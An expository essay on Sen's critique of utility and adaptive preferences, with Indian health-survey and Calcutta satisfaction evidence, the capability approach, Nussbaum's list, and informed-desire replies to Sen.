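Suppose one woman wants two meals a day and wants her son to live through the winter, and she gets both. Another wants a promotion, a larger kitchen, a month abroad and a quieter neighbour, and gets the first two. The first woman has fulfilled all her desires and the second only half of hers. An official who judged need only by the share of desires fulfilled would give any available money to the second.

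Sen's examples were the battered slave, the broken unemployed, the hopeless destitute and the tamed housewife, who may "have the courage to desire little". He did not claim that such people are happy, or that they have stopped wanting anything beyond their reach. If deprivation reduces their desires even partly, and more than comfort reduces other people's, the comparison between them will be wrong. Robbins's complaint was different. He held that science cannot compare one person's satisfactions with another's. For Sen, "the issue is not impossibility, but distortion", because the comparison might be perfectly possible and still mislead us.

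Most people will grant that hardship sometimes lowers expectations, but the second step is more controversial. A hedonist believes that things affect how well a person lives only through how she feels, so if the overworked man in Sen's example is truly content, he is well off, however much we pity him. Sen does not refute this, but asks whether we can possibly believe it and relies on the answer being no. The example may settle the matter for someone already unsure whether happiness is all that matters in a life, but not for a convinced hedonist.

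The strength of the example depends on what the person has got used to. Pigou's two undergraduates had also adapted to their hostels and luxury hotels, and his conclusion that the luxury made little difference is quite plausible. But by the same reasoning, hunger does little harm to people who have always been hungry. We need some view of what is important in a life, besides the feelings of the person living it, to accept the inference about hotels and reject the one about hunger.

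A desire theorist can answer Sen more easily than a hedonist can, because Sen's complaint about desire is partly that it is bad evidence. He wrote that the downtrodden may fail to desire something out of hopelessness, not because they think it worthless, and contrasted their desires with what they would value "on serious and fearless reflection". This suggests counting only the desires a person would have after such reflection, a remedy that later defenders of desire theories took up.

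### Sour grapes and lifelong habits

The philosopher Jon Elster had described a similar process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster thought that people do this without noticing, because it is uncomfortable to want what they cannot have. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available, as the Stoics recommended, and from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and found that she prefers the country will still prefer it when she is free to move back, whereas the fox would probably like grapes again if he could reach them. Elster asked why justice should depend on satisfying people's wants if those wants have already adjusted to what they are allowed to have.

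Elster and Sen are often cited together, but their arguments differ. Elster's fox changes his opinion of the grapes, whereas the people Sen described may value schooling or good food as much as ever and have only given up hope of getting them. Elster's objection also depends on how a desire arose. He has no complaint against a sick man who has deliberately taught himself not to mind being sick, since the man controls his own desires. For Sen, this man is still sick, and we cannot judge from his peace of mind how well he is living in other respects.

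The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described cases in which there had been no earlier desire to give up. She had met women in India who had grown up with their situation and had seldom seen an alternative:

- Vasanti, in Ahmedabad, stayed for years with a husband who drank and beat her. She thought the beatings painful and bad, but also part of what women have to put up with.
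- Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. The men were paid more and could move up to better jobs, which the women could not. She knew this and did not protest, since it was how things were.
- A group of women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they seem to have felt no anger about it and not to have thought of their condition as unhealthy. Afterwards they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

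The women in Andhra Pradesh became more discontented as they learnt more about how they lived and began to do something about it. If we had measured their welfare by their satisfaction, we would have counted the programme as a failure. Nussbaum's cases come from conversations and visits, with no comparison group, so they can show that adaptation happens but not how common it is.

These cases also involve two different problems, which cause trouble for different theories. Jayamma was not mistaken about her wages, but her sense of what she could ask for had shrunk. The women in Andhra Pradesh were at least partly mistaken about their own bodies. Suppose a woman has anaemia, does not know it, and very much wants to be healthy. Her preference for health is unsatisfied, so the view that welfare is satisfied preference correctly implies that the anaemia makes her worse off. Only her report is wrong.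 If she knows about the anaemia and has stopped wanting to be rid of it, the same view implies no loss of welfare from it, and Sen needs this kind of case to criticise the view. Most of the statistics in this debate, however, concern people who may misjudge their health.

### Widows and widowers after the Bengal famine

Sen's best-known evidence is from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, when the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017), a history of public health surveys in India, calls this the very first. When asked about their own health, nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, given how badly Indian widows fared for food and medical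 care.

Some of the difference may have been real. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports that about 55 per cent of Indian women aged sixty and over are widows, while only about 15 per cent of men that age are widowers. This is partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives, and partly because widowers remarry more often than widows. If the healthier widowers remarry, those who remain will be less healthy on average. That could explain why so many widowers complained, but not why almost no widow did, a year after a famine.

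A widow might have called her health good because she did not know that anything was wrong, because she compared herself with women who were worse off, or because she did not think her troubles worth mentioning to a stranger. Only the second reason closely resembles adaptation, and even then her standard of health has fallen, not necessarily her desire for it. The survey is good evidence that we cannot compare the health of men and women by asking them, but weak evidence about what the widows wanted.

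### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

*Health* (Sen, 2002), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, makes a similar comparison between places. Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, and almost all its young people could read, but it also had by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, where people died younger and schools and clinics were very poor, had one of the lowest rates. Across the states, reported illness was almost exactly the opposite of what we would expect from life expectancy. For the same diseases, people in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala. If we judged health by these reports, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

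Sen's explanation was that people who have had some education and can see a doctor are better able to recognise an illness. Someone who grows up among many diseases and few clinics may mistake a treatable symptom for a normal part of life. He made an exception for sensations, because someone who feels pain is in pain, whatever a doctor says.

Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested the idea on individuals. If disadvantaged people fail to notice that they are ill, people with little schooling should report less illness than people with a lot, or at least no more. The researchers used three large Indian surveys from between 1995 and 2004 to compare four kinds of answer, including whether people had been sick in the last 15 days and whether they rated their health as poor. On all four, people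 with no education reported more ill health than the most educated. The odds ratio for reporting any illness was 1.49, so if 10 in every 100 of the most educated people reported an illness, about 14 in every 100 people with no education would. The researchers concluded that we should be less dismissive of what people say about their health.

Their result rules out the idea that poor education conceals so much illness that the uneducated appear healthier than the educated, but poor education could still conceal a good deal. Suppose that 30 in every 100 uneducated people are ill and half of them know it, while 10 in every 100 educated people are ill and all of them know it. A survey would find 15 ill people per 100 in the first group and 10 in the second, an odds ratio of about 1.6, which is close to what Subramanian and colleagues found. The survey would rank the groups correctly but miss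 half the illness among the uneducated, a serious error for a government deciding where to build clinics.

Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of hypertension and lung disease with their diagnostic test results, and found that the reports greatly understated both conditions. This supports Sen's claim that people can be ill without knowing it. But high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so people may be unaware of it for reasons unrelated to low expectations.

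Srinivasan and colleagues returned to the comparison between states and found that Kerala's rate was also high in years other than the one Sen chose. It was already the highest in 1973–74, when the rate of new illness in Kerala's villages was almost twice the national average, and it was still the highest in 2014. They then used the 2014 survey, which covered about 333,000 people, to estimate how education, spending, age, sex and place of residence were each related to the chance of reporting an ailment in the last 15 days.

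Like Subramanian and colleagues, they found that educated people report less illness. People with more than 12 years of schooling had 41 per cent lower odds of reporting an ailment than people with none. With education and spending held constant, the odds in Bihar were still only 0.315 times those in Kerala. If 20 in every 100 people in Kerala reported an ailment, about 7 in every 100 similar people in Bihar would. This large difference isn't due to Kerala having more educated people, since educated people report less illness.

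This evidence only partly fits Sen's explanation. Education does not seem to make individuals report more illness, but living in a well-educated state with good clinics may, for instance because neighbours talk about their blood pressure and even uneducated people see doctors. Money may also make people report more illness. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor die younger. In the 2014 data the difference was small: the fifth of people who spent most were about 2 percentage points more likely to report an ailment than the fifth who spent least.

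The pattern also depends on the question. When people rate their health in general rather than list particular ailments, wealth and education both go with better ratings, according to *Gender Differentials in Self-Rated Health and Self-Reported Disability among Adults in India*. The share of men who called their health good rose from 28 per cent among the least educated to 57 per cent among the most. For example, a rich man diagnosed with diabetes can truthfully report the illness and also say that he is in good health.

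These answers are often not self-reports. In the 2014 survey, one person, usually the head of the household, answered for everyone in it. People had 1.68 times the odds of reporting an ailment when they answered for themselves. The surveys therefore miss some illness because a husband or father did not notice or mention it, rather than because a woman misjudged her own health.

### Illness that people live long enough to report

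Kerala's extra illness may also be real. As death rates fall in a region, chronic conditions such as heart disease and diabetes replace infections as the main burden, and Kerala is much further into this change than Bihar. Suppose 100 people in each state develop heart disease in the same year, and five years later 80 are still alive in Kerala but only 40 in Bihar. A survey will then find twice as many heart patients in Kerala, even if everyone in both states knows exactly how ill they are. Sen pointed out that Kerala's rate is higher at every age, so its older population doesn't fully explain the difference. But good treatment can keep ill people alive at any age, which would also make the comparison misleading.

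If this explanation is right, illnesses should last longer in Kerala. Srinivasan and colleagues report conflicting results on this. In their simple ranking of states, the average illness is shorter in Kerala than in Bihar and the other poor northern states. In their statistical model, which adjusts for age, income and other factors, chronic illnesses last over 800 days longer in Kerala than in Bihar. They call their findings tentative and do not settle the matter.

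Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In Indian cities, 54 people per 1,000 reported an ailment in 1995–96 and 118 did in 2014. The survey office suggested that people had become more conscious of their health. Srinivasan and colleagues replied that it had no evidence for this, and that the earlier survey covered a whole year and the later one only January to June. *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* finds that reports of heart and circulatory disease rose almost sevenfold over the same period, which could mean more disease, more diagnosis, or both.

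So the Kerala comparison is strong evidence for Sen's practical warning against ranking places by self-reported illness. It is much weaker evidence for his particular explanation, because differences in survival would produce the same pattern. Also, none of these studies asked people what they wanted, and a labourer in Bihar who misses the signs of tuberculosis still wants to be well.

### Satisfaction in Calcutta's slums

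Studies of poor people's life satisfaction come closer to the man in Sen's lecture. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Biswas-Diener and Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked as prostitutes in brothels, or slept on the streets. They asked how satisfied these people were with their lives as a whole and with particular parts of them, and what good and bad events they could remember.

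A blog post, *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), quotes averages from the book *Authentic Happiness*. On a scale from 1 to 3, satisfaction with life as a whole was 1.93, compared with 2.43 among students at Calcutta University. Satisfaction with family was 2.50, with food 2.55 and with one's own morality 2.56. Satisfaction with income was the lowest of the scores for particular areas of life, at 2.12, but was still above the midpoint of 2.

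These people had not adapted so completely that they thought their lives were good. They rated their lives half a point lower than the students did, on a scale that spans only two points, so the ratings at least ranked the two groups correctly. The score for food looks more like the adaptation Sen described. Very poor people in a slum were probably not eating well, and were more likely judging their food against what they could expect to get. Adaptation isn't needed to explain their high satisfaction with family, because poor people can have loving families and may have been telling the interviewers so.

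Biswas-Diener and Diener later interviewed 186 homeless people in Calcutta, in California and in a tent camp in Portland, Oregon, for *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*. The Americans were on average slightly dissatisfied with their lives, while the people on the pavements of Calcutta were on average satisfied. One explanation, following Sen, is that people in Calcutta had learnt to expect less. Biswas-Diener suggested another in *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, his account of the Calcutta work. He attributed much of the contentment he saw to relationships, and wrote that even the prostitutes often found comfort in their children and in one another.

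People in Calcutta may have been more satisfied because they expected less, in which case their answers would not show how badly off they were. They may also have been more satisfied because they had families and friends around them while the Americans were lonely, a difference that their answers would reflect but a comparison of incomes would miss. Both explanations could be true of the same person. We cannot tell from a satisfaction score which ones apply, and would need to know what these people would want if they thought they could have it.

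## What people are able to do and be: the capability approach, 1979 to 1993

If satisfaction is poor evidence of how well deprived people live, we can look at what they do and are able to do. Sen proposed this at the end of his Stanford lecture in 1979 and developed it over the next decade and a half. He began with the example of a cheerful disabled man, whom neither a utilitarian nor a believer in equal utility had any reason to help.

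### Equal goods

Rawls measured advantage by *primary goods* rather than utility, so his theory looked more promising. Primary goods are the things that every rational person presumably wants, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. His *difference principle* gives priority to the people who have least of them. It avoids giving extra income to a man who needs champagne and caviar to be as happy as his neighbours, because Rawls held people responsible for their own ends.

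The disabled man gets nothing extra either, since he has the same income and liberties as everybody else. Rawls argued in defence that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thought the problem went well beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and even body size. Primary goods would measure advantage quite well if people were all very similar.

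Sen called Rawls's concentration on goods a kind of fetishism, since goods matter for what they do for people. Utility reflects what goods do for people, but only through their mental reactions. Sen thought both measures leave out whether a person can do basic things such as move about, get enough to eat, find clothes and shelter, and take part in community life. He called these abilities *basic capabilities*, and suggested that people who care about equality should want to equalise them.

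A practical advantage of Rawls's measure is that a government can count incomes and list legal rights without investigating each citizen's body and circumstances. Sen later left open whether primary goods might serve Rawls's purpose of designing just institutions. He denied only that they measure how free people are to live as they wish.

### From a bicycle to a life

Sen gave the idea a mathematical form in his short book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, sets out the model, which we can follow with a bicycle:

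1. Person *i* has a bundle of commodities, *x*<sub>i</sub>. Here it contains only the bicycle.
2. The commodities have characteristics, *c*(*x*<sub>i</sub>). The bicycle can carry a rider and some shopping at a certain speed. The function *c* has no subscript because these facts are the same whoever owns the bicycle.
3. The person has some way of using those characteristics, *f*<sub>i</sub>, such as riding to work. This does have a subscript, because people differ in what they can do with a bicycle.
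4. The result is a list of *functionings*, *b*<sub>i</sub>, which are things the person does or is, such as getting about, seeing friends and being fit.

In symbols,

*b*<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*c*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)).

We can then ask how good these functionings are, which gives a valuation *v*<sub>i</sub>(*b*<sub>i</sub>), and how happy the person is with them, written *h*<sub>i</sub>(*b*<sub>i</sub>). Sen distinguished the valuation from the happiness. If a disabled man owns the bicycle but cannot ride it, his *b*<sub>i</sub> doesn't include getting about, though *h*<sub>i</sub>(*b*<sub>i</sub>) may still be high if he is cheerful.

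In the book, Sen named two faults of utility. *Physical-condition neglect* means looking at *h*<sub>i</sub> and ignoring the state of the person's body, which is part of *b*<sub>i</sub>. *Valuation neglect* means treating *h*<sub>i</sub> as if it were *v*<sub>i</sub>, although being happy with a life is not the same as judging it to be good. Happiness still counts, because being happy is one of the functionings people value and can appear in *b*<sub>i</sub> alongside being well nourished. Formally, *v*<sub>i</sub> looks much like a utility function, which is why some critics later claimed that the approach reduces to utility.

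So far the model describes one life. To describe what a person could do, Sen let her choose from a set *X*<sub>i</sub> of bundles that she can afford and a set *F*<sub>i</sub> of ways in which she can use them. Her *capability* is the set of all the combinations of functionings she can reach in this way:

*Q*<sub>i</sub> = { *f*<sub>i</sub>(*c*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)) : *f*<sub>i</sub> in *F*<sub>i</sub> and *x*<sub>i</sub> in *X*<sub>i</sub> }.

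Suppose a healthy woman and a man who cannot walk each have £100, which will buy a bicycle or a winter coat but not both. Neither has any other transport or warm clothes.

| What they buy and how they use it | The woman's life | The man's life |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, ridden | Gets about, cold | Not possible |
| Bicycle, left in the shed | Stays at home, cold | Stays at home, cold |
| Coat | Stays at home, warm | Stays at home, warm |

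They have the same money and face the same prices, so they are equally well off by the standard of income. But her capability set contains three lives and his contains two, and the life he lacks may well be the one both would have chosen.

### Why the same goods lead to different lives

In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) used the example of two people with identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled, to show that the characteristics of a good don't fully determine what its owner can do. In an example from his Cambridge lectures, one poor man has more money than another and eats more, but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thought it obvious that the first man has the lower standard of living. A person may also need more food because she is pregnant, does heavy work or lives somewhere cold.

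Other differences come from the society a person lives in. Adam Smith noticed that the clothes and shoes people need to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. Similarly, a man can keep up with his friends without a telephone in a village where nobody has one, but he needs one to lead the same social life in a city where everyone arranges to meet by telephone.

Sen applied this point to a dispute about poverty. Some researchers argued that the poverty line should rise with average income, while others thought that this confused poverty with inequality. In 1984 Rhodes Boyson, a British minister, told Parliament that Americans on the poverty line earned more than fifty times the average income in India. He suggested that people see more poverty as they grow richer so that they can be pleased not to be poor themselves. Sen's simpler explanation was that a person in a richer country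 needs more income to reach the same capabilities. Poverty can therefore be an absolute lack of capabilities, even though the income needed to avoid it is relative to how rich the country is.

For whole countries, Sen compared national product per head with life expectancy in 1984:

| Country | Product per head (US dollars) | Life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2,340 | 54 |
| Mexico | 2,040 | 66 |
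| Brazil | 1,720 | 64 |
| Sri Lanka | 360 | 70 |
| China | 310 | 69 |

Sen attributed the long lives of people in Sri Lanka and China largely to the public distribution of food and health care. He found a similar pattern in England and Wales, where men's life expectancy rose by about six and a half years between 1911 and 1921 and again between 1941 and 1951, but by only one to four years in each of the other decades from 1901 to 1960. The two decades of faster growth included the world wars, when the government distributed food and medical care more evenly.

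These figures show that richer populations do not always live longer, but the reasons are less clear. Under apartheid, most of South Africa's income went to a small part of its population, so many South Africans had far less than $2,340 to live on. In Britain, penicillin arrived in the same decade as food rationing and the National Health Service.

### The life chosen and the lives available

If the woman and the disabled man both buy the coat, they both stay at home and keep warm. Their functionings are now the same, but she could have had the bicycle and ridden it. This makes no difference in standard consumer theory, where a set of options is valued by the option the person takes, so she would lose nothing if all the others disappeared. Sen called this method *elementary evaluation* and thought it left out freedom.

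Sen's best-known example concerns two people who are equally undernourished. One is too poor to buy food, while the other could eat well but is fasting for religious reasons. Their nutritional statistics would be the same. Most of us would think that only the first needs help, and the difference lies in what each could have done.

Sen suggested two ways to take account of this. One is to value the capability set itself, on the ground that choosing is an important part of living. The other is to describe functionings more fully. He wrote *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set of options *S*. If *S* shrinks to *T*, the person may still choose *x*, but she now has *x*/*T*, a different *refined functioning*. The ordinary word "fasting" already describes a functioning in this way, since a person who goes without food is fasting only if she could have eaten.

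Refined functionings challenge the idea that choices reveal a fixed ranking. One of the most common consistency conditions in economics is that if you choose *x* from a set, you should still choose *x* when some of the other options are removed. Sen imagined someone who likes to read *The Times* when he could read any newspaper. If the government banned the others on the grounds that only *The Times* was authentic, he might prefer to read no newspaper at all, which would make sense even though it violates the condition.

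It is harder to say how much a set of options is worth. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed how easily an attempt to measure freedom can go wrong. They laid down three conditions for ranking sets of options:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, their ranking stays the same.

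Pattanaik and Xu proved that a ranking that meets all three conditions can only rank sets by their number of options, even though each condition looks harmless by itself. By the first condition, {walk} and {cycle} are equal, and by the third they remain equal when we add the bus to both. Repeating such steps shows that all sets with two options are equal and that any set with three options beats any set with two, so three dreadful jobs would offer more freedom than two excellent ones.

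Sen rejected the first condition, arguing that we cannot judge how free people are without asking how good their options are. A woman who wants to walk home has more freedom if walking is her only option than if her only option is to stay at the office all night. This is sensible, but it means that economists cannot use capability to avoid deciding what is valuable, because they must decide that before they can measure freedom.

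The fasting example is also compatible with the view that only actual lives matter, though people sometimes take it to refute that view. The faster is practising his religion and the starving person is not, so someone who holds the view can agree that their lives differ, provided that she describes them in enough detail. Sen accepted that the choice between his two methods was mostly a matter of form. With either method, an official who wants to know which person needs food has to find out what else each could have done.

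Capability is often easy to judge in practice. Sen pointed out that almost everyone who can live longer does so, which makes average length of life a fair guide to people's freedom to live long. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he also noted that capability covers only part of what we mean by freedom, because it concerns people's opportunities and not whether they are treated by a fair process. If a court sentences a woman without a proper trial, it violates her rights even if a fair trial would have ended in the same sentence and her opportunities might be no worse.

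### Well-being and agency

A person who fasts may be pursuing something other than his own good. *Rational Fools* had already distinguished a person's welfare from her commitments. Sen made this distinction part of his account of a person's life in his Dewey Lectures of 1984, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*. We can see a person as someone whose life goes well or badly, or as an *agent* with goals, which may or may not include her own well-being. He held that neither view can be reduced to the other.

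In each case we can ask what a person achieves or what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the four-part grid that Sen made from these distinctions in 1993. Suppose a nurse with a comfortable job gets the chance to work in a cholera camp, and she considers that work more important than her comfort. She goes, falls ill, and helps save forty patients.

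| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Her life goes worse | Unchanged, since she could have stayed at home |
| Agency | She achieves more of what she values | Greater, since she can now pursue a goal that was out of reach |

The nurse's well-being fell because she gained an opportunity and took it. We have to keep the four quantities apart to describe the case correctly, because we would conclude from her health and comfort alone that the offer had harmed her, and from her choice alone that it had made her better off. The grid also gives governments a reason to look at well-being freedom, since a government that had secured her a comfortable life would not have failed her when she gave it up.

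Sen also distinguished well-being from the standard of living. In an edict from the third century BC, the emperor Asoka observed that a misfortune to someone's friends or relations is an injury to him too, even if he is well provided for. Sen agreed that such a man's well-being falls, but thought that his standard of living does not, because the injury comes from outside his own life. In this scheme, well-being leaves out the commitments that count towards agency, and the standard of living leaves out sympathies as well.

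### Ranking lives without a single scale

A person may do better in one functioning and worse in another. Sen separated the question of which things have value from that of how much value each has, and showed that answering only the first is enough to compare some lives. One life *dominates* another if it has more of some valued thing and no less of any other. The Pareto principle applies the same reasoning to the utilities of different people rather than the functionings of one.

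Take four lives, scored for health and schooling on scales from 0 to 10:

| Life | Health | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 9 |

A, B and D each dominate C. A has much better health and the same schooling, and B and D have more of both. But none of the three dominates either of the others, so we have to compare the importance of health and schooling. Let health have a weight of *w* and schooling the remaining 1 − *w*. The totals are then

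A: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
B: 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*
D: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

A beats B when *w* is above 0.4, and D beats B when *w* is below 0.75. A beats D only when *w* is above about 0.56.

Suppose that people cannot agree on an exact weight but do agree that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Weight on health | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
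| 0.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Sen proposed accepting a ranking if every acceptable weighting produces it. The rankings common to all the weightings form their *intersection*. Here, every weighting ranks A and D above B, but the order of A and D depends on the weighting, so that pair stays unranked. The result is a *partial ordering*, because it ranks some pairs and not others. If further discussion narrowed the range to between 0.6 and 0.7, A would also rank above D. If people would accept any positive weights, only the rankings by dominance would remain.

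Leaving A and D unranked is different from calling them equal, because if they were equal, any small improvement to D would make it better than A. If D's schooling rises from 9 to 9.1, the two remain unranked, since A is still better at a weight of 0.7 and D is still better at 0.5. An official who could bring about only one of the three lives would know that B is the wrong choice, but would have to decide between A and D on other grounds or admit that either is defensible.

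Using weights takes more information than establishing dominance, for which we need only know which of two people is healthier. We must also assume that a point of health means the same amount at the bottom of the scale as at the top. A different way of scoring health would change what a weight of 0.5 means, so the range of weights can look more precise than it is.

Sen was not troubled by gaps in the ranking, and asked why economists should prefer being "precisely wrong" to being "vaguely right". He was criticising the use of national product, which appears to rank all countries on one scale. According to the World Bank, product per head grew between 1960 and 1982 by 5.0 per cent a year in China and 1.3 per cent in India, and China's was 19 per cent higher in 1982. These figures imply that China's product per head in 1960 was only 54 per cent of India's. (Sen wrote that India's would have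 been 54 per cent higher, which seems to be a slip.) But the economist Simon Kuznets had estimated that China's was about 20 per cent higher than India's in 1958.

The functionings were easier to compare. Chinese people lived to about 67 on average and Indians to about 55, and two-thirds of Chinese adults could read, compared with about a third of Indian adults. But between 16 and 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, while India, where newspapers and opposition parties could embarrass the government, had no comparable famine after independence. Sen also calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused about 3.3 million extra deaths in 1981, so that about every nine years India lost as many people as China had lost in the famine. Neither country did better on every measure. A single index would hide this, and the separate figures are more useful for deciding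 what each government should do next.

### Who decides what belongs on the list

Someone still has to decide which functionings have value and which weights are acceptable. In 1979 Sen thought that any application of the idea would depend on the culture, especially in the choice of weights. In the Cambridge lectures he distinguished a person's evaluation of her own life from an evaluation by the standards of her society, and thought each suited different questions. He cited *Poor Britain* (1985) as an example of the second. In that study, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used questionnaires to ask British people what they considered necessary. The answers were fairly uniform, and by that standard about five million adults and two and a half million children fell below the minimum.

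Nussbaum, who had pointed out to Sen that Aristotle also judged societies by how people function, wanted something more definite. In *Women and Human Development* she listed ten central capabilities:

1. Life of a normal length.
2. Bodily health, including food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity, including safety from violence and choice about having children.
4. Use of the senses, imagination and thought, with the education this needs.
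5. Emotions, including love, grief and justified anger.
6. Practical reason, or the ability to form and revise a plan of life.
7. Affiliation with others, on terms that protect self-respect.
8. Living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, through politics, property and work.

Martha Nussbaum argued that a life without any one of the ten capabilities on her list falls short of human dignity, and that governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in all ten. She wanted governments to secure capabilities rather than functionings, so that a citizen with plenty of food may still choose to fast. She also kept the items general so that each country could fill in the details, and regarded the list as open to revision.

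Nussbaum's best argument for a list comes from adaptation itself. If deprived people have learnt not to want what they cannot have, they may not ask for it in a public discussion either, and the people who gain from their silence will not raise the matter. The women in Andhra Pradesh who saw nothing wrong with their dirty water would probably not have put clean water on a list. Some capabilities are also worthless or harmful, such as a husband's power to beat his wife with impunity, and the goal of expanding capability alone gives us no reason to exclude them. A woman like Vasanti needs a law that protects her from such violence, whatever her neighbours think.

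Sen objected to a single canonical list of capabilities that theorists settle without public discussion. He accepted lists that people draw up for a particular purpose, and he named important capabilities himself. His best argument is that people's reasons for valuing something emerge partly through discussion, so a philosopher who fixes the list in advance decides a question that they should decide themselves. A good list also depends on its purpose and on the society. A survey of hunger needs different items from a constitution, and the minimum that people expect tends to rise as a country grows richer. The charge of paternalism, which critics have brought against both writers, underlies his objection.

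The disagreement about what belongs on the list is less pressing because there is evidence that ordinary people accept much of it. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark drew on a survey of what people in South Africa considered a good life. His results suggest that most people would endorse most of the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum mention. The people surveyed also valued resources and happiness, and Clark concluded that the distinctions between goods, functionings and utility are less sharp than Sen implied.

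Sen's answer to the question of authority depends on people being able to take part, so they must be able to speak safely, have some education and not be too hungry or frightened to attend. These are capabilities, most of them on Nussbaum's list, and it is hard to see how Sen could leave them entirely to the outcome of a discussion that cannot begin without them. Nussbaum cannot avoid weights altogether, because a government that cannot afford all ten thresholds has to decide which to reach first, and her list does not settle the order.

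The example of the women in Andhra Pradesh supports both sides. Their change of mind is the kind that Sen expected from public reasoning. But the government programme's designers already believed that women should have clean water and good health, whether or not the women asked for them.

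## How defenders of preference and desire replied, 1980s to 2010s

Many defenders of desire theories answered Sen by holding that a person's welfare depends on what she would want if she were informed and thinking clearly. On this view, the officials who brought clean water to the villages in Andhra Pradesh could have defended the programme without Nussbaum's list. They could have said that the women would want clean water once they knew what dirty water was doing to them, and the women did come to want it. Other writers gave up the claim that welfare *is* satisfied preference, but argued that economists should go on using preferences to measure welfare.

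### What an informed person would want

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose. The philosopher James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), counted only desires that a person forms by appreciating what the things desired are really like.

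In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead. Railton concluded that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. The definition distinguishes the two selves because their needs can differ. A fully informed Lonnie would have no use for a doctor, but he would want the ignorant Lonnie to see one.

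These theories deal well with mistakes. They explain why a disappointing purchase is bad for the buyer, and why the women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off before they complained. Jayamma, who carried bricks for less pay than the men, is a harder case because she already knew what they earned. But Railton required the information to be vivid as well as complete, so she would also have to know what it is like to earn a man's wage and move up to a better job. With that knowledge she might well want both.

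But suppose a woman brought up to serve her husband's family learns in vivid detail what an independent life would be like and still does not want it, because her upbringing gave her tastes that such a life would frustrate. According to the theory, she loses nothing by staying as she is. A defender may accept this, since she knows the facts and it is her life, or he may discount desires that deprivation has produced. But every desire comes from some upbringing, so to say which upbringings spoil a person's desires, he needs a standard that does not come from anyone's desires. Information therefore removes adaptation that depends on ignorance, and perhaps some that depends on a lack of imagination, but not adaptation that has changed what a person cares about.

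Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. A desire theorist who wants to keep his theory distinct from an objective list theory has to allow that counting grass may be the best life for this man. If we say that the man cannot have understood the alternatives, simply because he still wants to count grass, we have put an objective list into the meaning of "informed".

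It is also unclear whether there is always a fact about what an informed person would want. David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 questioned whether anyone could know what many possible lives are like to live and then compare them fairly. Trying one life changes how the next one seems. Someone who has lived in a city may be bored by a village she would have loved if she had lived there first, and neither order is the correct one.

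Economists met the same problem on a smaller scale when experiments showed that people's choices vary with how the options are presented. A cafeteria customer may take cake when cake comes first in the display and fruit when fruit does. Many behavioural economists tried to work out what she would choose if she made no errors. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this response, including the version that the philosopher Daniel Hausman endorsed, for assuming that each of us contains a rational agent whose stable preferences our psychology distorts. The customer may know exactly how both dishes taste and how they will affect her weight. If she still chooses by their position, she has made no mistake to correct, and we have no reason to think she has an underlying preference between the two.

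### Desires about other people's lives

Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You meet a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal, feel for her, and strongly want her to recover. She does recover, but you never meet her again or hear of it. If welfare is satisfied desire, her recovery has made your life go better. Parfit found this implausible, and most readers have agreed. Counting only well-informed desires doesn't solve the problem, because your desire involves no mistake.

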